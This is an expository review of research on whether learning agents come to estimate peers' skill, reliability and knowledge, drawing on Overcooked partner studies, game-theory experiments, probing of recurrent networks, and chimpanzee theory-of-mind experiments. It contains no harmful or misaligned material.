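Mikulik and colleagues' tasks contained no other agents, so their results support the general mechanism but do not show whether the premises hold in social tasks. The requirement that the best action depend on a hidden trait fails more often than one might expect. It fails if a costume reveals the trait, if the agent's own evidence is so good that the peer never changes the agent's choice, or if the episodes are too short for counting to help. In the title of their cooking-game study, Mon-Williams and colleagues state a similar condition, that partner modelling emerges "only when it matters".

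Training must include many peers because an agent that has met only five could learn to recognise each by some quirk of movement and memorise how to respond, which would not help it with a sixth. Even with thousands of peers, the agent learns the mix of peers in its training, which can mislead it later. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that agents trained this way act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. Suppose an ideal agent from the box task meets a peer that is right 60 per cent of the time, a kind it has never encountered. After six right choices and four wrong ones, the tally is +2, the odds are 81 to 1, and the agent expects the next choice to be right with probability 0.89. If the agent could also smell food, and the smell was right 70 per cent of the time, it would follow the peer when the two disagreed and do worse than if it had ignored the peer. The paper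 also describes changes to the training that made agents sensitive to such gaps in their knowledge.

Memory is probably the easiest requirement to meet in the box task, since a counter with four states scores 0.89. The agent needs more memory when it has to track several peers separately, or when much else happens between pieces of evidence.

The weakest premise is that optimisation succeeds. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption" and note that the network, the training algorithm and the type of task all affect whether it holds. Learning to act is also harder than learning to predict, because the agent has to improve its policy using experience that its own imperfect policy produces. Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the best policy and training reaches it, and say that researchers know little about the solutions networks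 reach otherwise. In the box task, the last-outcome rule is an obvious candidate for such a solution, because it needs one bit of memory and captures most of the reward.

If all four premises hold, the argument shows that the agent combines evidence over time. The argument also shows that the agent links this evidence to a particular peer, but only if training required it to tell peers apart. It does not show that the agent can use the combined evidence in a new decision, because training never rewarded that.

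### The behaviour-rule objection

Psychologists who study animals have argued about a similar problem for decades. Heyes describes a 1990 experiment in which Povinelli, Nelson and Boysen let chimpanzees choose between two advisers. One trainer was in the room when food went into one of four cups, and the other came in afterwards. Both then pointed to a cup, but only the trainer who had been present pointed to the right one. The trainers swapped roles at random, so the chimpanzees couldn't identify the informed trainer by appearance, but two chimpanzees learned to choose the cup that trainer pointed to.

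The chimpanzees might have understood that the trainer who had been in the room had seen the food, or they might simply have learned to pick whoever had been in the room. To test this, Povinelli and colleagues kept both trainers in the room and put a bag over one trainer's head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees preferred the cup of the trainer without the bag. But a later analysis found that they had chosen at chance in the first five trials, so they had probably learned a new cue during the test. Holding an artificial agent's weights fixed prevents it from learning through weight updates during a test, but a recurrent agent may still learn within the episode through its hidden state, so its first response is still the most informative.

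Sceptics such as Penn and Povinelli (2007) argue that an animal can't perceive knowledge or belief directly, so it has to go by things it can observe, such as who was present or which way someone was facing. They conclude that any explanation in which the animal uses these cues to attribute knowledge, and then acts on that attribution, has a rival in which it follows a rule linking the cues directly to the action. The two explanations predict the same behaviour in every test, though a more ingenious experiment would need a longer rule. Perner's rule for the Sally–Anne test is that a person who saw an object go into one place, and didn't see it move to another, will go to the first place.

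This argument does not rule out reliability beliefs, though. A peer's record of right and wrong choices is observable, and "follow peers that have been right more often than wrong" is already a behaviour rule. The sceptics can accept that an agent estimates its peer's reliability and still deny that it attributes any mental state to the peer. Their argument applies to claims that the agent understands why the peer is reliable, such as the claim that the agent knows what the peer has seen.

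Some researchers reject the argument even there. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes Call and Tomasello's answer to Premack and Woodruff that, in a broad sense, chimpanzees definitely have a theory of mind, though perhaps not one that includes false beliefs. *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* (2015) replies that the sceptics' problem is just a version of a general puzzle in the philosophy of science, the theoretician's dilemma. Whenever a theory uses something unobservable to connect observable causes with observable effects, one could in principle drop the unobservable and connect the observations directly. Physicists don't have to solve this puzzle before accepting evidence for electrons, and by the same reasoning psychologists don't have to solve it before accepting evidence for mindreading. The reply is persuasive against the claim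 that no experiment could count as evidence, but it doesn't help an experimenter who has to exclude a specific simpler rule.

Whiten has suggested a way to make progress with specific rules, and *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* calls it the closest thing to a criterion that both sides could accept. If three kinds of evidence about a peer each affect three decisions, an agent without any estimate of the peer needs nine separate links. An agent that combines the evidence into one estimate, and uses that estimate for all three decisions, needs only six. The second agent should also generalise differently, because a new kind of evidence that changes its estimate will change all three decisions at once.

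Heyes objects that such a result could still come from direct links. The new evidence might look like the old, or the animal might have learned to associate the two by often encountering them together. These possibilities are hard to rule out for an animal whose past was not recorded. The designer of an artificial agent can choose evidence that does not resemble the old evidence and never appeared with it in training, so Whiten's test should work better for artificial agents than for the animals he had in mind.

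Heyes criticises the animal experiments but doesn't endorse the sceptics' argument in its general form. She thinks researchers have taken too seriously behaviour rules whose only support was that somebody could imagine them, and have neglected simpler processes that experiments have shown to exist. For example, adults are slower to count the dots on the walls of a pictured room if a human figure in the middle can see only some of them, so they seem to register automatically what the figure sees. But when Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow, the effect was just as strong, so the figure had probably just drawn people's attention to one side, as an arrow does. The corresponding control for a learning agent is to replace the peer with a lamp.

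Heyes also proposes a positive test that relies on an animal's own experience. A raven first learns, by trying to look through two screens, that the one with a red border is transparent and the one with a blue border is opaque. From a distance, the screens differ only in border color. The raven then watches an experimenter bury food while a competitor sits behind one of the screens. If the raven takes more account of the competitor behind the red-bordered screen, it can't have learned to do so from how competitors behave there, because it has never watched a competitor behind that screen.

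Critics have answered that the raven might have concepts of transparent and opaque objects but no concept of seeing. Heyes considers this possible but unsupported by independent evidence. Results with animals have been discouraging so far, although few researchers have tried the method. A pilot study that gave two or three chimpanzees at most 24 trials each found no evidence of mindreading, and *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* also reports a negative result.

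### Learning from an expert without estimating anything

A learner can also come to resemble a knowledgeable peer internally without working out what the peer believes. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners that searched for rewards in a grid of 100 squares with walls. Four squares held rewards averaging 0, 25, 50 and 75, and each episode ended when the learner got a positive reward or after 40 actions. For the first ten episodes, the learner moved around alongside an expert that had already practised in the same grid for 120 episodes. The learner was then alone for another ten.

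Some learners ignored the expert, and the others used one of two simple copying rules. In decision biasing, the learner was more likely to choose moves that brought it closer to the expert. In value shaping, the learner added a fixed bonus to its estimated value of any action it saw the expert take in a given square. Keßler and colleagues combined each of these with two kinds of ordinary learning. Model-free learners only learned how good each action was in each square. Model-based learners also learned where each action led, and used this to practise on simulated moves.

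While the expert was present, every copying learner earned more than the best solo learner, and the value-shaping learners reached the expert's level. After the expert left, the model-free learners that had leaned towards it did worse than model-free learners that had never had an expert, because they had learned little about squares off its routes and had no map to use instead. Their model-based counterparts kept improving and eventually overtook all the others.

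Keßler and colleagues then compared the learners' stored values and maps with the expert's. The copying learners' values matched the expert's more closely than solitary learners' values did, except in the model-free learners that had leaned towards the expert. The model-based copying learners also had maps more like the expert's, and they kept their advantage over solitary learners when the experimenters moved the starting positions. After the experimenters swapped two of the rewards, performance fell at first, but the model-based learners recovered, and those that had copied ended with more accurate values than those that had not.

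No learner inferred what the expert wanted or believed. Copying took the learners to useful parts of the grid, where they learned from their own experience as usual. A close match between an agent's internal representations and its peer's is therefore poor evidence that the agent models the peer's mind, since both may simply have learned about the same places. Keßler and colleagues did not include learners that infer mental states, so the simulations don't show how much this would have added. They also never changed the walls, which would have been a harder test of the maps.

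The copying rules were part of the design, so the study doesn't show that reward alone would produce them. The learners also had no reason to judge their expert, because it was always a good one. The value-shaping bonus is the same whoever performs the action. If the expert had practised in a different grid and walked towards empty squares, the learner would have raised the value of those moves just as much, and only its own failures to find reward could have lowered it again.

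## Learning a partner's skill from shared reward alone

In a study presented at NeurIPS 2025, Mon-Williams and colleagues gave a learning agent partners of very different skill and rewarded it only for what it and its partner produced together. This is probably the most direct test so far of whether an estimate of a partner's skill can emerge from reward alone. Keßler and colleagues, by contrast, always supplied a good expert.

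### The kitchen and the partners

In Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a video game, two cooks share a kitchen. To deliver a soup, they must put ingredients into a pot, cook them, ladle the soup into a bowl and carry it to the counter. The study used five kitchens, none larger than five squares by five, with layouts that favour working together. Both cooks get the same reward, so the partner gains nothing by misleading the agent, and only its competence varies.

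The partner has two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup, and a separate frozen network carries out each one. The experimenters set a partner's speed at each subtask through a cooldown, the number of time steps between actions. In training, they drew the two cooldowns independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, which gives 36 possible partners. One partner might prepare ingredients quickly but wait nine steps between actions when serving.

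The agent can't see these cooldowns, but it has an unusual action that sets the partner's subtask. If the partner is quick with ingredients and slow at serving, the agent should assign it to ingredients and serve the soup itself. The best action therefore depends on a hidden trait of the partner, as the argument for emergence requires.

The agent is a recurrent network with a hidden state of 128 numbers. It trained for 15 million time steps and received a reward for each soup. During the first 5 million steps, it also received a gradually shrinking bonus for putting onions in the pot and cooking them. Nothing in the reward referred to the partner.

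### Results with new partners

For the tests, Mon-Williams and colleagues drew the cooldowns from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. They compared the agent with a network without memory and with a recurrent network trained with a single, unchanging partner. The agent earned more reward than either and divided the work better. The faster a partner was at ingredients relative to serving, the more time it spent on ingredients, and this relationship was strongest for the agent that had trained with many partners.

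The test partners were similar to the training partners. Cooldowns 2 and 3 are in both lists, and 8 lies between two training values. An agent that only sorted partners into "quicker with ingredients" and "quicker at serving" would handle most of them well. The experimenters also trained each network five times in each kitchen and kept the run with the highest return, so the results show that training can produce such an agent, but not how often it does.

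The network with a single training partner may also have done worse because it met unfamiliar situations. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents separately and then swapped their partners. In one kitchen, the average score fell from 163 to 59. They then trained new pairs that started their episodes from situations that had come up in games between strangers. These agents never trained with a stranger, but their average score with strangers was 140. Much of the original failure therefore came from unfamiliar situations rather than from poor understanding of the partner. An agent with many training partners also sees more situations. Mon-Williams and colleagues randomised the starting state of every episode, which probably reduces this problem but may not remove it. Unfamiliar situations are a less convincing explanation for the difference in how the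 agents divided the work.

### Reading the partner's speed from the agent's memory

The experimenters then paired the trained agents with 46 partners and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the partner's speed at each subtask from the agent's hidden state. At the start of an episode, these probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Accuracy on the hidden states rose as the agent saw more of its partner's behavior, and was highest for the agent that had trained with many partners and could direct them.

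Another agent trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't choose their subtasks. Probes recovered much less about the partner from this agent's hidden state, less even than from the network trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner modelling emerges when agents can influence what their partners do. This seems reasonable, since an agent has less use for knowing that a partner is slow if it can't move that partner off serving.

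Probes could also partly recover partners' speeds from the memory of the network trained with one partner, although it never needed to tell partners apart during training. A fast partner changes the kitchen more often, which leaves traces in any recurrent network's memory. Only probe accuracy above this network's level is evidence that varied training taught the agent to keep track of its partner.

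Some of that remaining accuracy may come from the agent's own decisions. An agent that directs its partner well usually assigns it the subtask it does faster, so a probe that detects the partner's current subtask can also guess its speeds. For the agent that could not direct its partner, the experimenters set the subtask and switched it halfway through, so knowing the subtask did not help a probe guess the speeds. Comparing only moments when the partners were doing the same subtask would remove this advantage.

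The probes were also trained and tested on the same partners, with 16 of each partner's 20 episodes used for training and four for testing. A probe could therefore do well by recognising individual partners. A stricter test would use partners left out of the probe's training.

### A change of partner

In a second experiment, half of the training episodes introduced a new partner at a random point in the middle. In every test episode, a partner that was fast with ingredients was replaced after 300 of the 600 steps by one that was fast at serving. Soup production dropped after the switch and then recovered in all three kitchens tested. The agent kept the first partner mostly on ingredients and the second mostly on serving. Its hidden state also shifted from values typical of episodes with the first type of partner to values typical of the second.

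The agent can therefore revise what it has stored before an episode ends. However, the two partners had opposite strengths, so the agent only had to detect that production had fallen and reverse its earlier choice. This takes very little memory, as does the last-outcome rule in the box task.

### Partners that act at random

The third experiment is more relevant to reliability because its partners make mistakes. Mon-Williams and colleagues took a partner that was good at preparing onions and made it act at random some of the time, from about 5 per cent of steps for a competent partner to 95 per cent for an incompetent one. If exactly one of the game's six moves is right at each step, these partners' reliability, q, ranges from 0.96 to 0.21.

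They also restricted the agent's observations to its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding, so it could see neither the partner nor the pot. The test used six new partners, three that acted at random in at most 10 per cent of steps and three that did so in at least 90 per cent. The agent that had trained with diverse partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for the recurrent agent that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for the agent without memory.

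The researchers conclude that even blind agents develop a model of their partners, but a simpler routine could work about as well. The agent could keep fetching onions until the pot won't take another, and then fetch a bowl. With a good partner, the pot fills early and the agent soon moves on to serving, while with a bad partner, the agent does most of the preparation itself. It would seem to be adjusting to its partner when it was only responding to the pot. This routine requires memory, because an agent holding an onion at the pot has to know whether it has just tried to add it, which could explain why the agent without memory did so badly. The agent trained with one partner may have learned to rely on that partner's timing.

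The partners in this experiment only prepared ingredients, so the agent had no subtask to assign. In the first experiment, the agent's memory held the least information about its partner under this condition. Probes could show whether the blind agent's memory holds more than that, but the published results for this experiment are soup counts.

### The partner or the switch

The first two experiments are open to a similar objection. Control over the partner's subtask amounts to a choice between two options, one of which produces more soup. The agent could try both, keep the better one, and try again when production falls. This is a bandit problem, which an agent can solve without representing a partner.

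Recurrent networks learned to do this in Mikulik and colleagues' bandit tasks, which involved no other agent. Earlier, in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 such episodes and tested it on new episodes of 100 choices each. The network lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the ideal solution. In one variant, the better option paid out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, as in the box task.

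A network that treated the kitchen as a bandit problem could produce all the main results of the first two experiments. It would put partners on the right subtask because that switch position earns more reward. Probes could recover the partner's speeds from its memory because the rewards depend on those speeds. It would recover from a change of partner by flipping the switch. Without the switch, it would have no rewards to compare, and its memory would contain less about the partner. The finding that influence matters therefore fits the bandit explanation equally well.

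The agent may also have learned the pace of the kitchen. Each episode had one kitchen and only one partner at a time, so a slow partner always coincided with slow serving in the kitchen as a whole. The agent seems to have attended to its partner only within a narrow range of conditions. Its own cooldown was always 2. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made the agent faster, it learned to work independently of its partner, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn a good policy.

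The sighted agent has better evidence than a bandit player, which gives some support to the idea that it estimates its partner's skill. It can watch its partner move, and could tell that the partner is slow long before the first soup is ready. If the agent usually picked the right subtask before it had tried both, it would have to be using information other than the payoffs. Analysing its first few choices in each episode could check this.

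Mikulik and colleagues found that a network that plays bandit problems well may not hold a clear estimate of the payoffs in memory. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) confirms this for the recurrent layers, but reports that after modules that learned to predict were added, the contents of another layer matched an ideal player's beliefs much more closely.

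### An experiment that would decide

To test whether an agent has learned about its partner or only about the kitchen, experimenters could have two partners with opposite strengths take turns in the same episode. One would be red and the other blue, with the colours reassigned each episode so that colour alone doesn't predict skill. The agent would work with red, then blue, then red again. An agent that has stored something about each partner would set the switch correctly as soon as red returns, while one that has only learned which position currently earns the most reward, or how fast the kitchen runs, would keep the setting that suited blue. The agents in the published study had no reason to keep a separate record of each partner, so the experimenters would need to train new ones on these episodes.

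An agent could still pass by remembering "ingredients" for the red partner and "serving" for the blue one, without estimating how skilled either partner is. The experimenters could rule this out by changing the agent's speed while a partner is away. Suppose that in 100 steps, partner A can either prepare ingredients for 6 soups or serve 3, while partner B can either prepare ingredients for 4 or serve 1. The agent can at first do 4 of either, but later can prepare ingredients for 8 or serve only 2. Since every soup needs both subtasks, the slower cook limits how many soups the pair can finish.

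| Partner | Agent's speed (ingredients / serving) | Soups with partner on ingredients | Soups with partner on serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 / 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A | 8 / 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 / 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 8 / 2 | 2 | 1 |

At first, both partners should prepare ingredients. After the change, A should serve but B should stay on ingredients. An agent that remembered only the best setting would treat them alike and get one wrong. An agent that remembered how fast each partner was could get both right immediately, if it had practised with other combinations of speeds in training. An agent that had stored the payoffs of both settings could also succeed, but knowing that A yields 3 soups when serving and B only 1 already amounts to an estimate of how well each serves.

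Mon-Williams and colleagues also suggest testing whether the agent adapts sooner when it starts an episode with its hidden state from an earlier episode with the same partner. In the same kitchen, that hidden state could contain only a good switch setting. Faster adaptation would be stronger evidence that the agent had learned the partner's skill if it also occurred in a different task. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to partner models that carry over between tasks, and proposes one based on the partner's capabilities.

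### Telling opponents apart

An earlier experiment went further in one respect, by changing the agent's memory. It used matching pennies, a game where two players each pick one of two coins. One player wins if the picks match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who picks at random can't be exploited, but can't exploit a predictable opponent either. In *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game* (2022), Ostrow, Yang and Seo trained a recurrent network against 310 computer opponents. Some repeated a fixed pattern, some based their picks on recent choices and results, and some looked for biases in the network's picks. The opponent changed every 150 rounds. The network received only its last pick and whether it had won.

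The network adapted to a new opponent within about 20 rounds. By then, a linear classifier could identify the opponent's type from the network's hidden state with 95 per cent accuracy, rising to 100 per cent after 50 rounds. The classifier still worked after the network had played 450 rounds against other opponents, so the network's representation of each type was stable.

Ostrow and colleagues then shifted the network's hidden state towards the values for a different opponent, without changing the part that directly controlled its choice. The network's winnings fell to chance, which suggests that it had been using the information about its opponent. But disturbing any important part of its memory might ruin its play, so the evidence would be stronger if the network had begun to play in a way that suited the other opponent.

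The bandit objection also applies to this network. One of the held-out test "opponents" was an ordinary two-armed bandit, which did not respond to the network's choices. The network performed about as well on it as a network trained specifically for that problem. It had apparently learned to identify whatever was producing its wins and losses, whether or not it was another agent.

### Uncertainty about who is a friend

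The agents in the kitchen and in matching pennies faced one other player at a time. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, also trained agents in groups, where they had to treat some peers differently from others.

Baker used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 2. In a single round, defecting earns a higher reward whatever the other player does. Agents that learn together, each for its own reward, often end up always defecting, even over many rounds.

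During training, Baker made agents share rewards in proportions that changed from episode to episode, and gave each agent only a noisy reading of those proportions. If a fraction w of an agent's reward comes from the other player's payoff, defecting against a cooperator is worth

(1 − w) × 4 + w × (−2) = 4 − 6w,

while cooperating is worth 2. Cooperating is therefore better if w is above ⅓, and the same threshold applies against a defector. An agent with a poor reading of w has to judge from the other player's behaviour whether they are on the same side.

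Baker then tested the agents in the original game, with no sharing and no noise. They cooperated with each other, and defected more often against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Baker also tested whether agents kept track of reputations, using a three-agent version in which two played while the third watched. In one test, the agent only watched until the last round, then played for the first time, against a peer that had always cooperated or always defected. It defected more often against the defector, so it had learned from how that peer treated others. Agents trained without reward sharing, or with sharing but no uncertainty, never learned this.

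In a second test, the agent first played a few rounds with a cooperative peer. That peer then played against a player that always defected, and finally the agent played both. This is harder because the cooperative peer may have defected in response to the defector, and an agent that judged each player by its last move would then punish both. Baker's agents cooperated more with the earlier partner, up to 60 per cent more in some training runs, but far from perfectly. They did so only if they had often trained against earlier versions of their peers' policies, which made the peers' behaviour more varied. Baker later found that reputations emerged more reliably if training included agents that benefited from each other's losses.

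Of these experiments, Baker's second reputation test comes closest to requiring agents to keep a separate record of each peer. But Baker didn't look for such records in the agents' hidden states, and the agents were tracking their peers' willingness to cooperate, not their skill.

### Agents that infer whom they are playing

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that agents learn about their peers when they have to. It also used the prisoner's dilemma, but without sharing any rewards. Its recurrent agents played half of their training games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents. Each simple opponent had its own chances of cooperating, which depended on the previous round. The agents weren't told whom they faced. Over games of 100 rounds, the learning agents came to cooperate with each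 other. When they trained only with another learner, or received information about the opponent at the start, they defected.

Telling agents more about their opponents makes them cooperate less. The explanation Weis and colleagues give is that an opponent can manipulate an agent that adapts to it during a game. They froze one such agent and trained another against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, getting it to cooperate while taking an unfair share of the reward. When two extorters met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to adapt during the game, so this pressure disappears.

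One of the two training methods also taught the network to predict the course of the game. An ordinary reward-only method also led to cooperation in the full experiment, although some pairs of extorters trained this way later went back to defecting. The frozen agent shows a risk for any learner that judges peers by their recent behaviour, since a peer that has learned how the learner updates can exploit it.

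*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) reports a similar result from a cooperative game that rewarded four agents for predicting each other's actions. When all four learned together, recurrent agents scored 9.97, but even agents that received no observations scored about 9, because the group had settled on predictable actions. When the researchers replaced two of the four with unfamiliar agents, the recurrent agents' score fell to 4.80. They then trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Recurrent agents learned to use their memory to follow the cycles, while agents without observations failed. The same kind of network can therefore ignore its partners or keep track of them, depending on which partners it trains with.

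### Which partners to train with

Training with more varied partners doesn't always help. In the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues compared five ways of producing training partners for the cooking game Overcooked. One method searched systematically for partners that differed in how often they picked up onions, picked up dishes and filled pots. It produced the most varied behaviour, but the agents trained with these partners did worst with new ones, scoring 0.24 compared with 0.38 to 0.51 for the other methods.

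The partners in this population behaved differently from one another, but their scores varied much less than those in the other four populations, so an agent had less to gain from telling good partners from bad ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because among the other four, the population with the least variation in scores gave the best results.

Hedayatian and colleagues also measured how much reward an agent lost when its partner changed in the middle of an episode. An agent that has adapted to one partner should do worse when another replaces that partner. The agents that did best with new partners lost the most, while those trained with the most varied behaviour did slightly better after a change, so they had probably learned a routine that ignored the partner. Across the five populations, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.7 with performance. This is weak evidence at best,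 because 14 of the 120 possible orderings of five items would give a correlation at least that high by chance. The measure also doesn't show what the agent had adapted to, because a bandit player that kept an outdated switch setting would lose reward too.

In *PopGen* (2026), however, agents trained with more diverse partners earned higher rewards with new ones, although the gains levelled off beyond a population of four. Two older methods had produced cooks that mostly fetched onions, so agents trained with them got little practice with partners that preferred other work. The results may be compatible if diversity helps only when partners differ in ways that require different responses. If the same routine works with every cook, an agent has no reason to tell them apart, even if their habits differ.

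*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports better results in Overcooked from varying the kitchens as well as the partners. Such training could also help with the bandit objection. If an agent meets the same partner in several kitchens that each have a different best switch setting, it can't rely on remembering one setting, but it can still choose the right one by knowing how fast the partner works.

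## What a peer has seen: knowledge and false belief

A partner that is slow in the kitchen at the start of an episode is usually still slow a minute later, so an agent can learn about its skill gradually. But a peer's knowledge can go out of date in a single step, for example if someone in the box task moves the food while the peer is out of the room. The peer is as skilled and honest as before, but it will now walk to the wrong box. To predict this mistake, an agent has to keep track of which events the peer saw, as a child does in the Sally–Anne test.

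Chimpanzees and gridworld agents can't answer questions about a story, so experimenters watch what they do when a stronger rival wants the same food. This design, called competitive feeding, comes from chimpanzee research, and all the experiments with artificial agents below borrow from it.

### Competitive feeding

Hare, Call and colleagues introduced the design in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000). A subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one waited in rooms on either side of a middle room, where a person put down two pieces of food. The dominant took nearly all the food it could see and reach. When a small barrier hid one piece from the dominant but not from the subordinate, subordinates went for that piece much more often than for the one in plain view. Because subordinates might have been watching where the dominant was heading and going elsewhere, the experimenters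 gave them a head start in some trials, so that they had to choose before the dominant came in.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, ran eight further experiments and robustly replicated the finding that subordinates obtained more hidden than visible food. The amount of food is a weak measure because a subordinate that chose at random would also get more of the hidden pieces, since the dominant takes the visible ones. Which piece the subordinate approaches first is better evidence.

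Working out what a rival can see now is also easier than working out what it knows from earlier. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, tested the harder case with one piece of food and two cloth bags that served as barriers. The food always ended up on the subordinate's side of one bag, out of the dominant's sight, so the scene at the moment of choice was the same in every condition and only the earlier events differed. In the "uninformed" condition, the experimenters kept the dominant's door shut while they placed the food. In the "misinformed" condition, the dominant watched them place the food, but they then shut the door and moved it behind the other bag. Each condition had a control in which the dominant watched all the same steps.

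Nine subordinates competed against higher-ranking rivals, in 33 pairs. They obtained more of the food when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than when it knew where the food was. Their success did not change across the four sessions, so they probably had not learned a trick during the experiment. They also held back more often when the dominant had watched the food being hidden than when it was uninformed. Six of seven animals also held back less often when the dominant was misinformed, but this difference was not statistically significant.

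In a second experiment, Hare and colleagues sometimes replaced a dominant that had watched the hiding with one that had not. The subordinates adjusted, which suggests that they remembered who had seen the food and not merely that somebody had. In a third experiment, the dominant had seen only one of two pieces of food being hidden, and the subordinates showed no consistent preference. Hare and colleagues attribute this to the changed nature of the competition.

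These results are better evidence that chimpanzees track ignorance than that they track false beliefs. Neither a misinformed dominant nor an uninformed one knows where the food is now, so a subordinate can treat both as harmless. According to teaching material from the Open University, the chimpanzees distinguished informed rivals from uninformed ones, but not uninformed rivals from misinformed ones. *Differing views*, a later study of how chimpanzees judge a competitor's perspective, lists several other experiments in which the animals failed to attribute false beliefs.

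An even simpler explanation is that chimpanzees avoid any food a dominant has looked at. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes how Kaminski and colleagues tested this "evil eye" hypothesis. Two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three buckets, two of which held food. Both animals had seen one piece go in, but only the subject had seen the other. When the competitor had already chosen, out of the subject's sight, subjects avoided the bucket that both knew about, since it was probably empty by then. In the control condition, the subject chose first, while both pieces were still there. If subjects were avoiding food just because the competitor had looked at it, they should have avoided the piece it had seen in both conditions.

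### Penn and Povinelli's three stages

Penn and Povinelli, who argued that animals may only follow rules about behaviour, also proposed a better version of the test. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues summarise it in *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* (2022). The test uses two pieces of food of different sizes and several buckets. In Stage 1, the subject learns to find food on its own. In Stage 2, it competes with a dominant competitor that has seen everything and always takes the larger piece. Only subjects that learn to settle for the smaller piece go on to Stage 3, which consists of at least eight new scenarios. In these, the dominant may have missed someone hiding one piece, or later removing, moving or swapping the food.

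Stage 2 ensures that the subject understands the competition, but it also teaches a shortcut, "if a dominant is present, take the smaller piece". This shortcut fails in Stage 3 when the dominant doesn't see the larger piece go in, because the larger piece is then safe to take. A subject could still pass that scenario with another shortcut, "take the larger piece if something blocked the dominant's view". This second shortcut fails when the dominant missed only the smaller piece, because the dominant will still go for the larger one. Each scenario is therefore a control for others, and the evidence comes from the whole pattern of choices. The subject must also succeed in Stage 3 without being trained on it, because training could teach it a separate response for each scenario.

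### Agents that learn what a peer can see

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt to teach part of this skill by reinforcement learning. A subordinate agent was placed in a gridworld with a dominant peer and one piece of food, in one of more than 20,000 possible starting layouts. The agent gained 1,000 points for eating the food if the dominant peer couldn't see the food, and lost 1,000 if the peer could. It also lost 0.1 points per time step, and the episode ended when it ate or after 100 steps. The agent was a recurrent network trained for 20 million steps.

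Labash and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the agent learns more easily from an egocentric view, which turns with the agent, or from an allocentric view, which is like a fixed map. They first trained networks on labelled examples to predict whether the dominant could see the food. With the allocentric view, accuracy exceeded 90 per cent after four passes through the data. With the egocentric view, it reached only about 83 per cent after twenty.

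Reward training reversed the order. The only agent that learned the task well had an egocentric view and egocentric moves, such as "forward" and "left". It ate the food in 93.4 per cent of the layouts where it should have, and avoided it in 99.3 per cent of those where it should not. An agent with a map and compass moves scored 78.5 and 95.9 per cent. An agent with an egocentric view and compass moves ate only 32.6 per cent of the safe food, probably because it couldn't tell which way it was facing and so didn't know which move would bring it closer. The avoidance scores overstate how well all of these agents learned, since an agent that never moved would score 100 per cent. Eating safe food is the better test, but it measures navigation as well as judgement.

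In three of the four kinds of agent, a linear probe could reliably read from the network whether the dominant saw the food. The probe worked better on later layers than on the raw input, and best around the last convolutional layer and the recurrent layer. Some of the networks' processing therefore combined the positions of the food and the dominant with the direction the dominant faced.

The agents needed only a short rule, however. The dominant had an unobstructed 180-degree field of view, so when it faced east, it could see the food unless the food was to its west. The reward depended only on where the dominant was looking, not on what it did next, so a floodlight pointing the same way would have posed the same problem. Labash and colleagues acknowledge that the agents probably used simple cues and did not reconstruct the dominant's view. Psychologists call the ability to judge whether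 someone else knows about an object "level 1" perspective taking, and children and chimpanzees pass tests of it without training. Labash and colleagues call their own result "level 0", meaning the same behaviour after extensive training on the same task.

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023), in *The SocialAI School*, made the geometry harder by adding obstacles in one version of a similar task. The agent earned a reward for eating an apple only if the peer wasn't watching, so it had to choose when to eat. According to *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access*, some of the chimpanzees in the 2000 study also waited until the dominant chimpanzee had left or turned away.

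An agent could do fairly well at this task without considering the peer, for example by eating apples surrounded by obstacles. Kovač and colleagues therefore trained a second agent in the same environment but removed the peer from its observations. They trained a third agent with no peer in the environment and rewarded it for every apple. Over eight training runs each, the normal agent did better than the one that couldn't see the peer, so it was using the peer's position or gaze. It did worse than the agent trained without a peer. Kovač and colleagues see that gap as room for improvement, but some of it may be unavoidable, because even an agent that judged the peer's view perfectly would sometimes have to wait or give up.

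In training, the agents received a bonus for seeing varied things in addition to task reward, because this had worked best in pilot experiments. The baseline without a visible peer is still a useful addition to Labash and colleagues' design, because it shows how much of a score comes from the peer, which the percentage of correct choices does not.

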